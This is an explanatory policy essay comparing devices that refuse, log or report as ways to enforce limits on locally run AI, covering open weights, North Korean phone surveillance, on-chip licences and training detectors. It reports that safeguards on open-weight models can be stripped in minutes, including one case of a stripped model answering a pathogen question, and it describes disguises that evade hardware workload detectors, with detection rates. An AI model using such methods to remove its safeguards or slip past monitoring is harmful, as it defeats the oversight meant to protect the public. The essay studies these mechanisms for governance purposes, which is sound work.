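# Devices that refuse, devices that log and devices that report: three ways to enforce limits on local AI use

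## Why limits on local AI use raise the question of the device

Local AI use means running or retraining an AI model on one's own hardware, with no company in between. Most people instead use AI through an app or website that sends their words to a company's data centre, where the company can enforce limits on use. When no company is involved, the obvious candidate to enforce limits is the device that runs the computation, such as a laptop, phone or desktop computer, which engineers call the endpoint. A device can refuse certain computations, log its activity, or send information about its use to an authority. These designs have very different effects on the owner's privacy and on the power of the state. Some people also argue that a rule enforced by refusal will eventually need logs and reports to back it up, and much of the dispute over such devices is about whether they are right.

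### Models, weights and copies

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as what defines the model's behaviour. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in enormous amounts of text, measures how far the model's output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. For the leading models, training still takes a data centre.

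Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's request into numbers, runs them through a series of multiplications with the weights, and produces an answer one fragment of a word at a time. This doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of training on new examples that changes how a finished model behaves. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, notes that people can fine-tune models on their own devices or on fairly cheap rented ones.

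Who can do any of this depends on who holds the model's weights. Ferrari (2026) explains in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that a closed model's weights never leave the provider's control, and customers reach the model through an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Such models are often only partly open, since many developers withhold the training data and parts of the code. For limiting use, though, the weights are what matter, because anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it.

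Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. Özcan and colleagues write that these models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and pass on the file indefinitely. Licence terms have not helped much. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work. Users can also remove the safeguards that developers train into a model once the weights are out. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that this can take minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus in a lab, saying that the aim was to start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

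### What a provider can do and nobody can do at home

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and sends every answer. Sokhansanj, whose paper reviews the literature on local AI, points out that this lets the provider watch usage, enforce safety rules and set prices that shape what people do. Users notice this control when the provider's software refuses a request with a stock reply. It often refuses legitimate requests too, such as questions about education or political organising. The platform can also log each prompt and response with little extra effort.

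A court can also order a company to hand over those records. According to Ferrari, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were stored on its servers.

Nobody is in that position when a person runs a model at home. Once the weights are downloaded, the model works without an internet connection, and Sokhansanj observes that outsiders cannot monitor such use without hacking into the machine. Government measures against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, do not cover this use. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their stores. The Italian regulator forbade the company to process data from Italy, while Australia and several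 American agencies kept the app off government devices. All were responding to an app that sent users' words to servers in China. As Ferrari points out, DeepSeek's open weights send no data anywhere when they run on a user's own hardware.

Open-weight models don't always run on the user's own computer, where limits are hard to enforce. Many businesses run them on rented servers, so the law can still regulate a cloud company. Sokhansanj considers that case easier to oversee, because a data centre takes heavy investment and has a physical location.

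People also run AI locally for reasons other than evading limits. Researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports. Lawyers worry that a cloud provider's logs could expose a client's secrets, or even cause the client to lose the legal privilege that protects them in court. Other users want a tool that no company can reprice, restrict or withdraw. A device that logs or reports would take away some of the privacy or control these people bought the hardware for. The evidence of harm is thin. Sokhansanj concedes that misuse of local AI is hard to trace and that the case for its dangers is mostly extrapolated from AI in general.

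### What runs on a personal computer in 2026

A personal computer can run a model only if the model's weights fit in its memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 54 gigabytes. Rounding every number to four bits, a form of compression called quantization, reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Actual files are a little larger.

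*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes an August test of a model of exactly this size from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 17-gigabyte model ran offline on a laptop and, from a single prompt, wrote a working web page for drawing labelled boxes on photographs. It could also be very slow, taking 21 minutes at its default setting to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it took just over two minutes, but the bicycle was worse.

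The same sum shows why the largest open models do not fit on a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about eleven times the 128 gigabytes of memory available in the top MacBook Pro. Ferrari writes that personal machines get a tier of smaller models, many of them trained on the output of the flagship models. The models in that tier can still get larger. Manufacturers planned more than thirty Windows laptops for autumn 2026 around a chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for models of roughly 120 billion parameters.

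Better models have improved local AI more than better machines have. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) identified the strongest open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at several dates between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout, while the best score on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, rose from 10 to 47. (The scores are for uncompressed copies of the models. According to the article, four-bit compression usually lowers them by one to three points.) So a law that froze home hardware at today's level would not stop people from doing more with it as models improve.

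A home user's model lags behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of open-weight models by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. It used a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which allows comparison over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

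Models small enough to run on a laptop are further behind closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists 306 and 303 as the top scores for models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. Both are below Ergo's score. Closed models must therefore have passed them at least as long ago as they passed Ergo's, so the lag is six months or more. A machine with 128 gigabytes of memory can run somewhat larger models, which may score a little better.

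The research group Epoch AI had calculated something similar in August 2025, finding that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be longer. Small models also know less. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found that two of them matched OpenAI's GPT-5 overall at its medium and low settings. But on a test of factual knowledge and of avoiding invented answers, they scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5.

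A law that binds only providers therefore still covers the most capable systems. Judging by benchmarks, it covers any given level of ability for roughly six months to a year, until a comparable model can run on hardware that no provider controls.

### The kinds of limit under discussion

A ban on a use forbids an act, such as making sexual images of children, whatever model the person uses. Police can enforce such a ban as they enforce other criminal law, after the act and based on evidence. But preventing the act on a private computer would require a mechanism on the computer itself.

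Banning a model means banning the file that contains its weights. MacCarthy wants the US government to outlaw models that have failed a mandatory safety assessment, and to enforce the ban at Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights, and at cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world within minutes of release, so only law-abiding people would go without. MacCarthy replies that gun laws face the same objection and still improve public safety, and that a model driven underground loses its appeal to ordinary companies and users. This is persuasive for ordinary companies, but a ban would do much less about a person who already has the file or gets it from a friend on a memory stick.

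A cap on training might require permission to train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A high cap would affect only data centres, but enforcing one low enough to cover fine-tuning at home would require metering computation in the home.

Limits on owning chips apply at the point of sale. The best-known example is the US export controls meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centres. They restrict who can get the hardware, but do little to restrict what a lawful owner computes on it.

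### The American dispute of 2026

Bans on models became an active policy issue in Washington in the summer of 2026. MacCarthy reports that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They meant these as retaliation for alleged distillation, in which Chinese models are trained on the outputs of American ones.

Industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta and well over a hundred other organisations also signed. Anthropic did not sign. The letter concedes its critics' main factual point, that developers lose control of the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that prohibition is still the wrong response because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar strength.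 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found nobody willing to lead the other side in public, and noted that even the hostile parts of the administration had stopped short of asking for a full ban. The essay also predicted that a ban would follow quickly once criminals used open models to do serious damage. If that is right, lawmakers may have to choose an enforcement method in a hurry.

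In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models before release, but decided not to publish it. The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Brew suggests that open models are exempt because anyone can strip their safeguards after the review, and because the administration wants American companies to build more of them. MacCarthy argues that the exemption makes little sense. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to release the weights of its successor.

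On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its first finding is that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb, for example, runs customised Alibaba models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending is a poor measure of how far the technology has spread. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

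Two large companies, Airbnb and DoorDash, briefed the investigators. A private owner who runs a model from a 17-gigabyte file on a laptop gives no such briefing and leaves no contract or cloud account to inspect. To enforce its rule in that case, a government has to build some means of enforcement into the device.

Under a law against AI-made sexual images of children, a refusing laptop would detect the request, stop the computation and keep no record of it. A logging laptop would record the attempt in a file that an investigator could read later. A reporting laptop would report the attempt to the police, or to a company that passes the report on to them.

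## What separates refusing, logging and reporting

All three laptops in this example first check what the user has asked for. None of them can pick out an illegal image without also checking the legal ones. They differ in whether the device keeps anything after the check and in who finds out.

### Five steps

Enforcement on a device has up to five steps. The device senses something about a computation, such as the words of a prompt, the finished image, the model file a program is loading, or the number of arithmetic operations the chip has performed. A detector then classifies the computation as covered by the rule or not. The device acts on the result, usually by blocking the computation, but it could also slow it down, change the output or show a warning. It may record the event, and it may send information about it to someone else.

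Here, "record" means information that remains after the device has acted and that a person could later read. The data every computer holds briefly in memory while it works does not count.

A refusing device takes only the first three steps. The fourth step defines a logging device, which may have no detector if it logs everything and leaves the judging to whoever reads the log. The fifth step defines a reporting device, whose reports reach an authority directly or eventually. A reporting device may let the forbidden computation run, just as a silent alarm doesn't stop a burglar.

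| Design | Sense | Classify | Act | Record | Send | Who can learn of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing device | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | The person using it |
| Logging device | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes | No | Anyone who can open the log |
| Reporting device | Yes | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes | Whoever receives the report |

Saying that a device "only blocks things" can obscure how much it inspects. If one request in ten thousand breaks the rule, a refusing laptop that catches it has also examined the other 9,999. The owner is protected because the laptop discards the results of those checks.

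Whether a device refuses, logs or reports does not determine how closely it examines what its owner does. A device can check the seal on a file without understanding its contents, but a detector for sexual images has to analyse the image itself. A logging device that only counts a chip's operations may therefore hold very little information about its owner, while a refusing device may read every prompt and then discard the text.

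Some rules also can't be enforced without a record. A cap on the total amount of training requires a running total, whereas a detector can check a single image without information about past use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie in which small circuits across a chip hold a usage allowance. The allowance falls with each authorised computation, and the circuits stop the chip when it reaches zero. Such a chip refuses, but it also has to store a number that reflects past use.

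### Four questions about control

Two laptops could both be refusing devices and block the same images, one using a list that parliament fixed in a statute and the other using a list that a ministry replaces every night. But the nightly list gives the ministry a power over people's computers that the statute does not. Four questions help identify such differences, and they apply to all three designs.

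Companies as well as governments could set the rules. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that chip companies could enforce their own terms of service this way, for example against customers who link large numbers of gaming cards to train AI.

It matters who can change a device's rule remotely, because an update could add a new category of forbidden computation or switch on a recording step that the device did not have when the owner bought it. A device that accepts no updates avoids both dangers, but nobody can repair its detector if it is faulty.

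The effect of a log depends on who can read it, and the effect of a report depends on who receives it. A log that opens only with the owner's key has a different effect from one that opens with a key held by the police, even if both contain the same entries. An alert can go to a parent, a manufacturer or a prosecutor, and changing the recipient may require only a new address in the software.

### Cases near the boundaries

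A device that blocks forbidden requests and keeps only a count of them is already a logging device by the definition above, though a very sparse one. Engineers would want the count to check whether the detector works. The strict definition is justified because even a count can cast suspicion on a lawful owner. If the detector wrongly flags one permitted request in a thousand, an owner who makes 10,000 lawful requests will end up with a count of about ten, which an investigator could mistake for ten attempts at a crime.

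A log that only the owner can read is closer to a diary than to surveillance, as long as nobody can force the owner to open it. But the record still exists, and its privacy depends on the device's security and on the law about who may demand access. A change in either can expose entries from years earlier.

A device that alerts a parent sends information to someone else, as a reporting device does. Apple announced a feature of this kind for young children's phones in 2021. But a parent is not a public authority and often owns the phone, so the device counts as a reporting device here only if the company also gets a copy and passes it on. The difference may seem small to the child, and it is also small technically, since a system that can alert a parent has most of what it needs to alert the police.

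A chip that must fetch a new licence every week is harder to classify. The licence is a signed digital permission, and without it the chip stops or slows down. The issuer learns from each request that a particular chip is switched on and still in service, and may learn roughly where it is from the network address. If the licence's only limit is that it expires after a week, the issuer learns almost nothing about what the owner computes, and the chip is best classed as a refusing device with a remote switch. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because whoever can withhold the licence has leverage over everyone who depends on the chips.

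If the licence covers an amount of computation instead of a period, requests for renewal show the issuer how much the chip is used, even though nobody writes a report. An owner who uses up 100 hours' worth and asks for more after five days has run the chip for about 20 hours a day. If the issuer is an authority, or passes the figures to one, the chip is a reporting device.

Attestation is a cryptographic proof by a device that it runs approved, unaltered software. In a typical design, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the device starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature and computes a short fingerprint of that software, which would change if anyone altered the code. For each check, a remote verifier sends a new random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the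 fingerprint with those of approved versions. The new number prevents the device from reusing an old answer. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already has built-in keys, a signed start-up process and attestation reports.

A device that attests only that it is intact is not a reporting device, because the verifier learns that the device was on and that its software, including any detector, is the approved version, but nothing about what the owner did with it. The same technique can also attest to use. Ansari's examples include proof that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset, or that total training stayed below a threshold. Sending such proof to a regulator is reporting, even if the regulator never sees the model or the data. The proof depends on secure hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive code,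 which Ansari treats as a warning.

A device that keeps its log until an officer at a checkpoint reads it is a logging device, because it sends nothing. But if officers routinely stop people without suspicion, as in North Korea's system, the log in effect becomes a report to the authority.

### North Korean phones and tablets

North Korea has close to seven million mobile subscribers, according to Herald Economy (2026). Their smartphones run a modified version of Android and connect only to a closed domestic network. Outsiders know the software mainly from a few smuggled devices. 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017) describes what three researchers at the German security company ERNW found on a tablet called Ullim. One of them, Niklaus Schiess, later examined a newer phone and tablet with the journalist Martyn Williams. The two main technical accounts are not fully independent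 because Schiess worked on both.

The device refuses files by checking their digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Williams and Schiess explain in *Project Reveal* that the device accepts two kinds of signature. The government signs official apps and media, and the device itself signs what its owner creates, such as photographs. When someone transfers a file to the phone, the phone checks its type and signature and deletes it if either check fails. On the Ullim, at least, apps must also be on an approved list.

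This detector classifies files by where they came from, so it does not have to recognise a South Korean drama. A smuggled film and a friend's holiday picture both fail the check. The first North Korean smartphones did not have this check, but between 2012 and 2014 the authorities pushed users to install an upgrade that added it. The upgrade made phones that people already owned much less useful to them.

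Other refusals are narrower. The BBC's *North and South Korea are in an underground war* reports that a phone smuggled out of North Korea in late 2024 replaces South Korean variants of words with North Korean ones when the user types them. Herald Economy gives the example of "South Korea" becoming "puppet region". Daily NK, a news service in Seoul, found that a newer model lets users take screenshots, but not of certain content related to the country's leaders.

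It can be hard to tell from outside whether a device is refusing or broken. Hou (2026), in *North Korean smartphone stops working when taken to South, Chinese blogger says*, reports that a blogger's North Korean phone turned orange and got stuck restarting after its owner took it to South Korea. The cause could be a built-in rule about location or an ordinary fault, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

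The same devices also keep logs. On the Ullim, a background program called Red Flag took a screenshot every time the user opened an app and saved the browsing history. Another app, Trace Viewer, let the user view these records but not delete them. Florian Grunow of ERNW thought the purpose was to remind people that the government could find out anything they did on the tablet.

Accounts of later phones differ on how often they take screenshots. Williams and Schiess describe screenshots at random moments. Fortune (2025) reports one every five minutes and attributes this to the BBC. The BBC's long article on the smuggled phone covers the word replacement but does not mention screenshots. Phone models may behave differently, so the five-minute figure may not apply to all North Korean phones.

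All these devices carry out the same steps, but the accounts show that owners of the newer ones can't read the record. The Ullim's owner could open the screenshots. On the Pyongyang 2425, a phone released in 2019, Williams and Schiess found only icons with a date and time, and tapping them did nothing. Fortune reports that only the authorities can open the files on the smuggled phone.

Another kind of log is stored inside the files it tracks. North Korea's desktop operating system, Red Star, adds the time and a code for the machine to a file each time someone opens it. Insinuator's *Woolim* (2016) reports that this can be used to trace where a file came from and how it spread. Whoever seizes the last copy can reconstruct the chain without seizing the other machines. The Ullim has the feature too, but 38 North considers it of limited use there because the signature check already stops people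 from sharing files directly.

People then collect the evidence. Williams and Slavney (2024) write in *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* that agents of Group 109, a unit of the Ministry for State Security, often stop people in the street to check their phones. A contact inside the country told ASIAPRESS (2025) that patrols go through messages, photos and videos, confiscate suspicious phones and have specialists recover deleted data. These accounts describe officers reading ordinary content. The screenshots also give them a record that the owner cannot edit beforehand.

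An incident in the city of Hyesan shows that such a search can expose private material. According to ASIAPRESS, inspectors approached two students who were watching a phone with earphones in. One student asked whether the inspectors had a warrant and smashed the phone. The inspectors assumed it held illegal material and arrested the couple, who turned out to have been hiding intimate videos of themselves. A refusing device would have allowed those videos, since the phone itself had made and signed them.

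North Korea has practical reasons to check devices by hand. The Ullim has no built-in communications hardware. Williams and Slavney think scarce electricity makes routine surveillance over a network unlikely in many rural areas in the near future. Williams and Schiess found no evidence that the state was exploiting phone metadata, such as who contacted whom, on a large scale. Street checks need many officers and reach only some phones, and people who are caught can often pay a bribe. Automatic reporting would avoid these limits, so moving from logging to reporting would matter even in North Korea.

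### Two published taxonomies

Research on AI chips uses different categories. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose: seven for monitoring what people use computing power for, six for verifying claims about that use, and seven for enforcement. Ansari also rates how close each mechanism is to working, which can help a government choose among them. For instance, on-chip metering still needs research, while export controls are already in force.

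The three categories group mechanisms by purpose, though, which is a poor guide to privacy. They do not separate a record that stays on the chip from one that goes to a government, which is the main difference for a private owner. Under monitoring, the on-chip metering entry includes both counters that a regulator might consult and caps that halt a chip at a set number of operations. The caps can work without anyone outside seeing the count. The categories also overlap, since expiring licences appear under both verification and enforcement. Several of the mechanisms, such as cloud billing records and the suspension of customers' accounts, require a provider, so they have no equivalent for local AI use.

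O'Gara and colleagues make a simpler distinction between verifiable reporting and policy enforcement, which is closer to the difference between reporting and refusing. Their distinction has no separate category for a log that stays on the device until somebody asks for it. The same mechanism can also serve both purposes. A chip that proves its location helps its owner show that it wasn't smuggled, but the same proof could help a government find chips in a forbidden country and deactivate them.

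Many of the reports that O'Gara and colleagues have in mind would be voluntary, made by a company to show a regulator or a rival that it is following the rules. A home computer that reports on its owner is different, even if the cryptography is identical. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments expand surveillance, and they call for limits on what third parties can see.

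Both taxonomies cover whether a record or report is true, which the five steps miss. A log is of little use to a regulator if the owner can rewrite it, and much verification research is about preventing that. But O'Gara and colleagues aim their proposals at the chips used to develop the most advanced AI. They expect rules for such chips to have little effect on other computing, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for local AI use would have to cover ordinary laptops and gaming cards, so they would lose that advantage.

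## How a device can refuse an AI computation

A rule for ordinary laptops and gaming cards has to work on machines whose owners choose the software. When someone types a request to a local model, the program that runs the model turns the text into numbers. The operating system gives that program memory and files, software called a driver passes the program's instructions to the graphics chip, and the chip does the arithmetic. Engineers could build a refusal into any of these layers, or into the model's own weights. Their choice determines which rules the device can enforce, because each layer works with different information.

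### From the model down to the chip

Developers already train most chat models to decline certain requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so a model refuses through the same computation it uses to answer. It can refuse a request based on its meaning, even if the request is in slang or another language. But this kind of refusal is also the easiest to remove at home, which MacCarthy reported can take minutes.

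The program that runs the model has access to the full prompt and answer, so it can pass both to a classifier, a smaller model that labels text or images as permitted or forbidden. It can then withhold anything labeled forbidden. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, group such filters with trained refusals because both limit what a model says without reducing its abilities. Customers cannot replace a filter on a company's servers, but a laptop's owner can avoid a local filter by installing a different program, and many popular programs of this kind are open source.

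The operating system can compute a fingerprint of a file of weights, as attestation does for software, and refuse to open the file if the fingerprint is on a list of banned models. This check takes little computation and almost never blocks the wrong file. But any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so the list misses every altered copy, and people alter weights for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to fit in memory. A list of approved files blocks altered copies too, because the system refuses every file that isn't on it, much as North Korean phones refuse unsigned media. Owners then can't run a model that nobody has approved, including one they fine-tuned themselves.

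The driver and the firmware (the chip's built-in software) handle instructions before they reach the circuits. This software can recognise a type of work from the operations it uses and how it moves data through memory. The chip itself can count operations and measure time, temperature and power.

| Layer | Information available | What it can refuse | Main weakness on a home machine |
|---|---|---|---|
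| The model | Meaning of the request | A kind of request | The owner can retrain the model |
| The program that runs it | Full text or image | A kind of request or answer | The owner can use another program |
| Operating system | Files and signatures | A known file, or any unapproved one | Altered copies escape a list of banned files |
| Driver and firmware | Pattern of instructions | A type of workload | Works only if the chip rejects altered software |
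| Chip | Operations, time, power | An amount of computation, or any use without a licence | Cannot tell a permitted purpose from a forbidden one |

The layers with the most information about meaning are also the easiest for owners to replace. To make a rule about content hold on home computers, a government would have to lock the layers together. The chip would start only an approved operating system, which would open only approved programs, all of which would contain the filter. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* points out that most modern phones and some laptops already have hardware that accepts only approved system software. But extending the lock to every program that could run a model would stop people from freely writing and running their own software, which is a much bigger change to the personal computer than a rule about certain images suggests.

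### Arithmetic and purpose

If a user asks a local model for a birthday poem and then for help forging a prescription, the chip receives both requests as lists of numbers and multiplies them by the same weights. The poem may take more arithmetic than the forgery if it is longer.

The numbers do encode the prompt's meaning, since the model could not answer without it. To recover that meaning, a detector would need to know which model is running and how that model represents words, and then interpret the result. A chip with such a detector would be reading the prompt. Moving the detector from software into hardware makes it harder to remove but no less intrusive. Ma and Forzani mention on-chip classification of a model's behaviour as one possibility, but note that it relies on advances in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model mean.

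Measurements that seem unrelated to content can also reveal some of it. Some models process each fragment of text with only a few of their many sub-networks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite research that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which sub-networks were used. A rule that lets a chip collect very detailed measurements may therefore expose more than its drafters expect.

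Ma and Forzani designed circuits that slow AI work down by restricting a graphics chip's memory system. In simulations of an Nvidia data-centre chip, cutting one resource to an eighth reduced speed by up to 80%, which would make a job take five times as long. Shrinking the chip's shared cache, a small store of fast memory, slowed the reading of a long prompt but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Adding a delay to the same cache slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. The circuits can therefore target one stage of AI work, but they rely on an on-chip detector or a signed command from a trusted authority to activate them.

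Some devices can refuse a computation without detecting it, because their hardware is poorly suited to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that can run finished models but are too inefficient to train them. Some existing chips would probably be hard to train on because they lack operations that training needs, but turning this into a dependable barrier would take more work. In a home, such a chip would prevent fine-tuning but allow all uses of a finished model, including harmful ones.

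A cap on the amount of computation is also imprecise. Keep the Future Human proposes starting limits of 10^27 operations for the total computation behind a model's output and 10^20 operations per second for its speed, both far beyond a home machine. But Keep the Future Human acknowledges that a fixed cap would cover smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, and eventually individual graphics cards. A limit meant for data centres could therefore extend to gaming computers without anyone deciding that it should. Better algorithms could also force regulators to lower the cap.

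### Licences that run out

A chip that needs a licence to run can refuse a computation without recognising anything about it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version for firmware. The licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature, checks that it hasn't used this licence before, and starts counting down. When the count reaches zero, it stops computing until it has another licence.

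A manufacturer could send this firmware to some chips it has already sold. Petrie estimated that a first working version would take about three months to build and a sturdier one six. But all the protection sits in one place, where a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the authorisation check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block has its own allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops and generates a new random number, which the chip sends to an authoriser, normally through the owner. The authoriser signs a reply that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key, a code in its wiring that can verify signatures but cannot make them. If the signature is genuine, the block tops up its allowance and resumes.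 As in attestation, using a new number each time prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.

Each block also does a small job the chip needs, such as steering data left or right. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie designed the chip to stop unless it receives permission to continue, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection.

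This is still only a design. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then need another four years to spread widely. The design could also lock lawful users out of their machines. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Licences would have to last for days so that a network failure did not stop work. Petrie also admits that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use.

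The design suits data centres, where chips run for long periods, much better than homes. Every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. A laptop that its owner switches off at night would need new permission each morning, and would not run a model on a flight without internet access. Offline use is one of the main reasons to have a local model. The firmware version could store spare licences, but each shutdown would waste the rest of the current one.

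Policy proposals tend to leave home chips out for other reasons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards if they stop anyone from stockpiling them for large clusters. Most of the mechanisms it discusses for preventing malicious use would be a poor fit for these cards, and recalling the uncontrolled cards people already own would probably be impractical.

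Petrie's firmware proposal mentions that a licence application could include the chip owner's identity, location and purpose as well as a random number. A home computer that had to send those details to a regulator would be a reporting device, however little information its circuits held about the work. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks could permit only particular model weights, or keep a tamper-resistant log of what the chip has computed. Whether a chip with these blocks refuses work or logs it would then depend partly on how the next version uses them.

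### Telling training from other work

Petrie expected licensing firmware to be simpler than a limiter that recognises a type of workload. A limit on hours needs only a counter, but a device that refuses training must first detect it. Training leaves a physical trace in its energy use. Inference only passes text forward through the weights. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an update to apply the adjustments. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reason that training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

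The older evidence came from data centres where nobody was trying to disguise their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model, but warns that the result may not apply to the largest AI systems in commercial use. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their work.

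Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia graphics card, three of them consumer cards, including one in a laptop. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise for AI training and retrained the detector to catch them. The detector was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. In the hardest test, the evaders could study an earlier version of the detector. The detector then caught between 43% and 87% of training under disguises it had not been trained on.

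Gargiulo and Kulp took measurements from outside the machine by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre card, and recording five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. It also caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried, after being trained on the other disguises. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88% until they added a rule to detect when the weights change, which raised detection to 98% or more. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

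A government could therefore plausibly detect training in data centres where the operator cannot tamper with the measurements. At home, the owner controls the machine. As Gargiulo and Kulp note, the owner's software can forge the readings or replay old ones, and no improvement to the classifier solves that. Rahman and Tajdari's result assumes hardware that protects the readings and the detector from the owner. An outside probe doesn't require trusting the machine, but it requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site, which inspectors might manage at a few hundred data centres but not in millions of homes.

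A detector trained on the other eight models of graphics card made no mistakes on undisguised work on the laptop's card, so consumer cards were not themselves the obstacle. But most home machines have only one graphics card, and in the tests disguised training was harder to catch on one card than on several linked cards. In both studies, the hardest training to detect was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights and so needs less computing power.

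False alarms matter more on a device that refuses work, because each one would interrupt a legitimate user. The detector judged 30-second stretches, so if it wrongly flagged 3.06% of them while someone played a game, the card would interrupt the game nearly four times an hour. The errors would probably cluster, making a few games unplayable while most ran normally. In a separate test on undisguised work alone, the classifier made no such errors, which suggests that some false alarms result from trying to catch people who disguise their work.

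Even a perfect workload detector would only establish whether the card is training a model. It could not distinguish making an illegal image from making a legal one, because both are inference. Workload detection therefore offers almost no help in enforcing a rule about what people ask a finished model to do, and the device would still have to read the request.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

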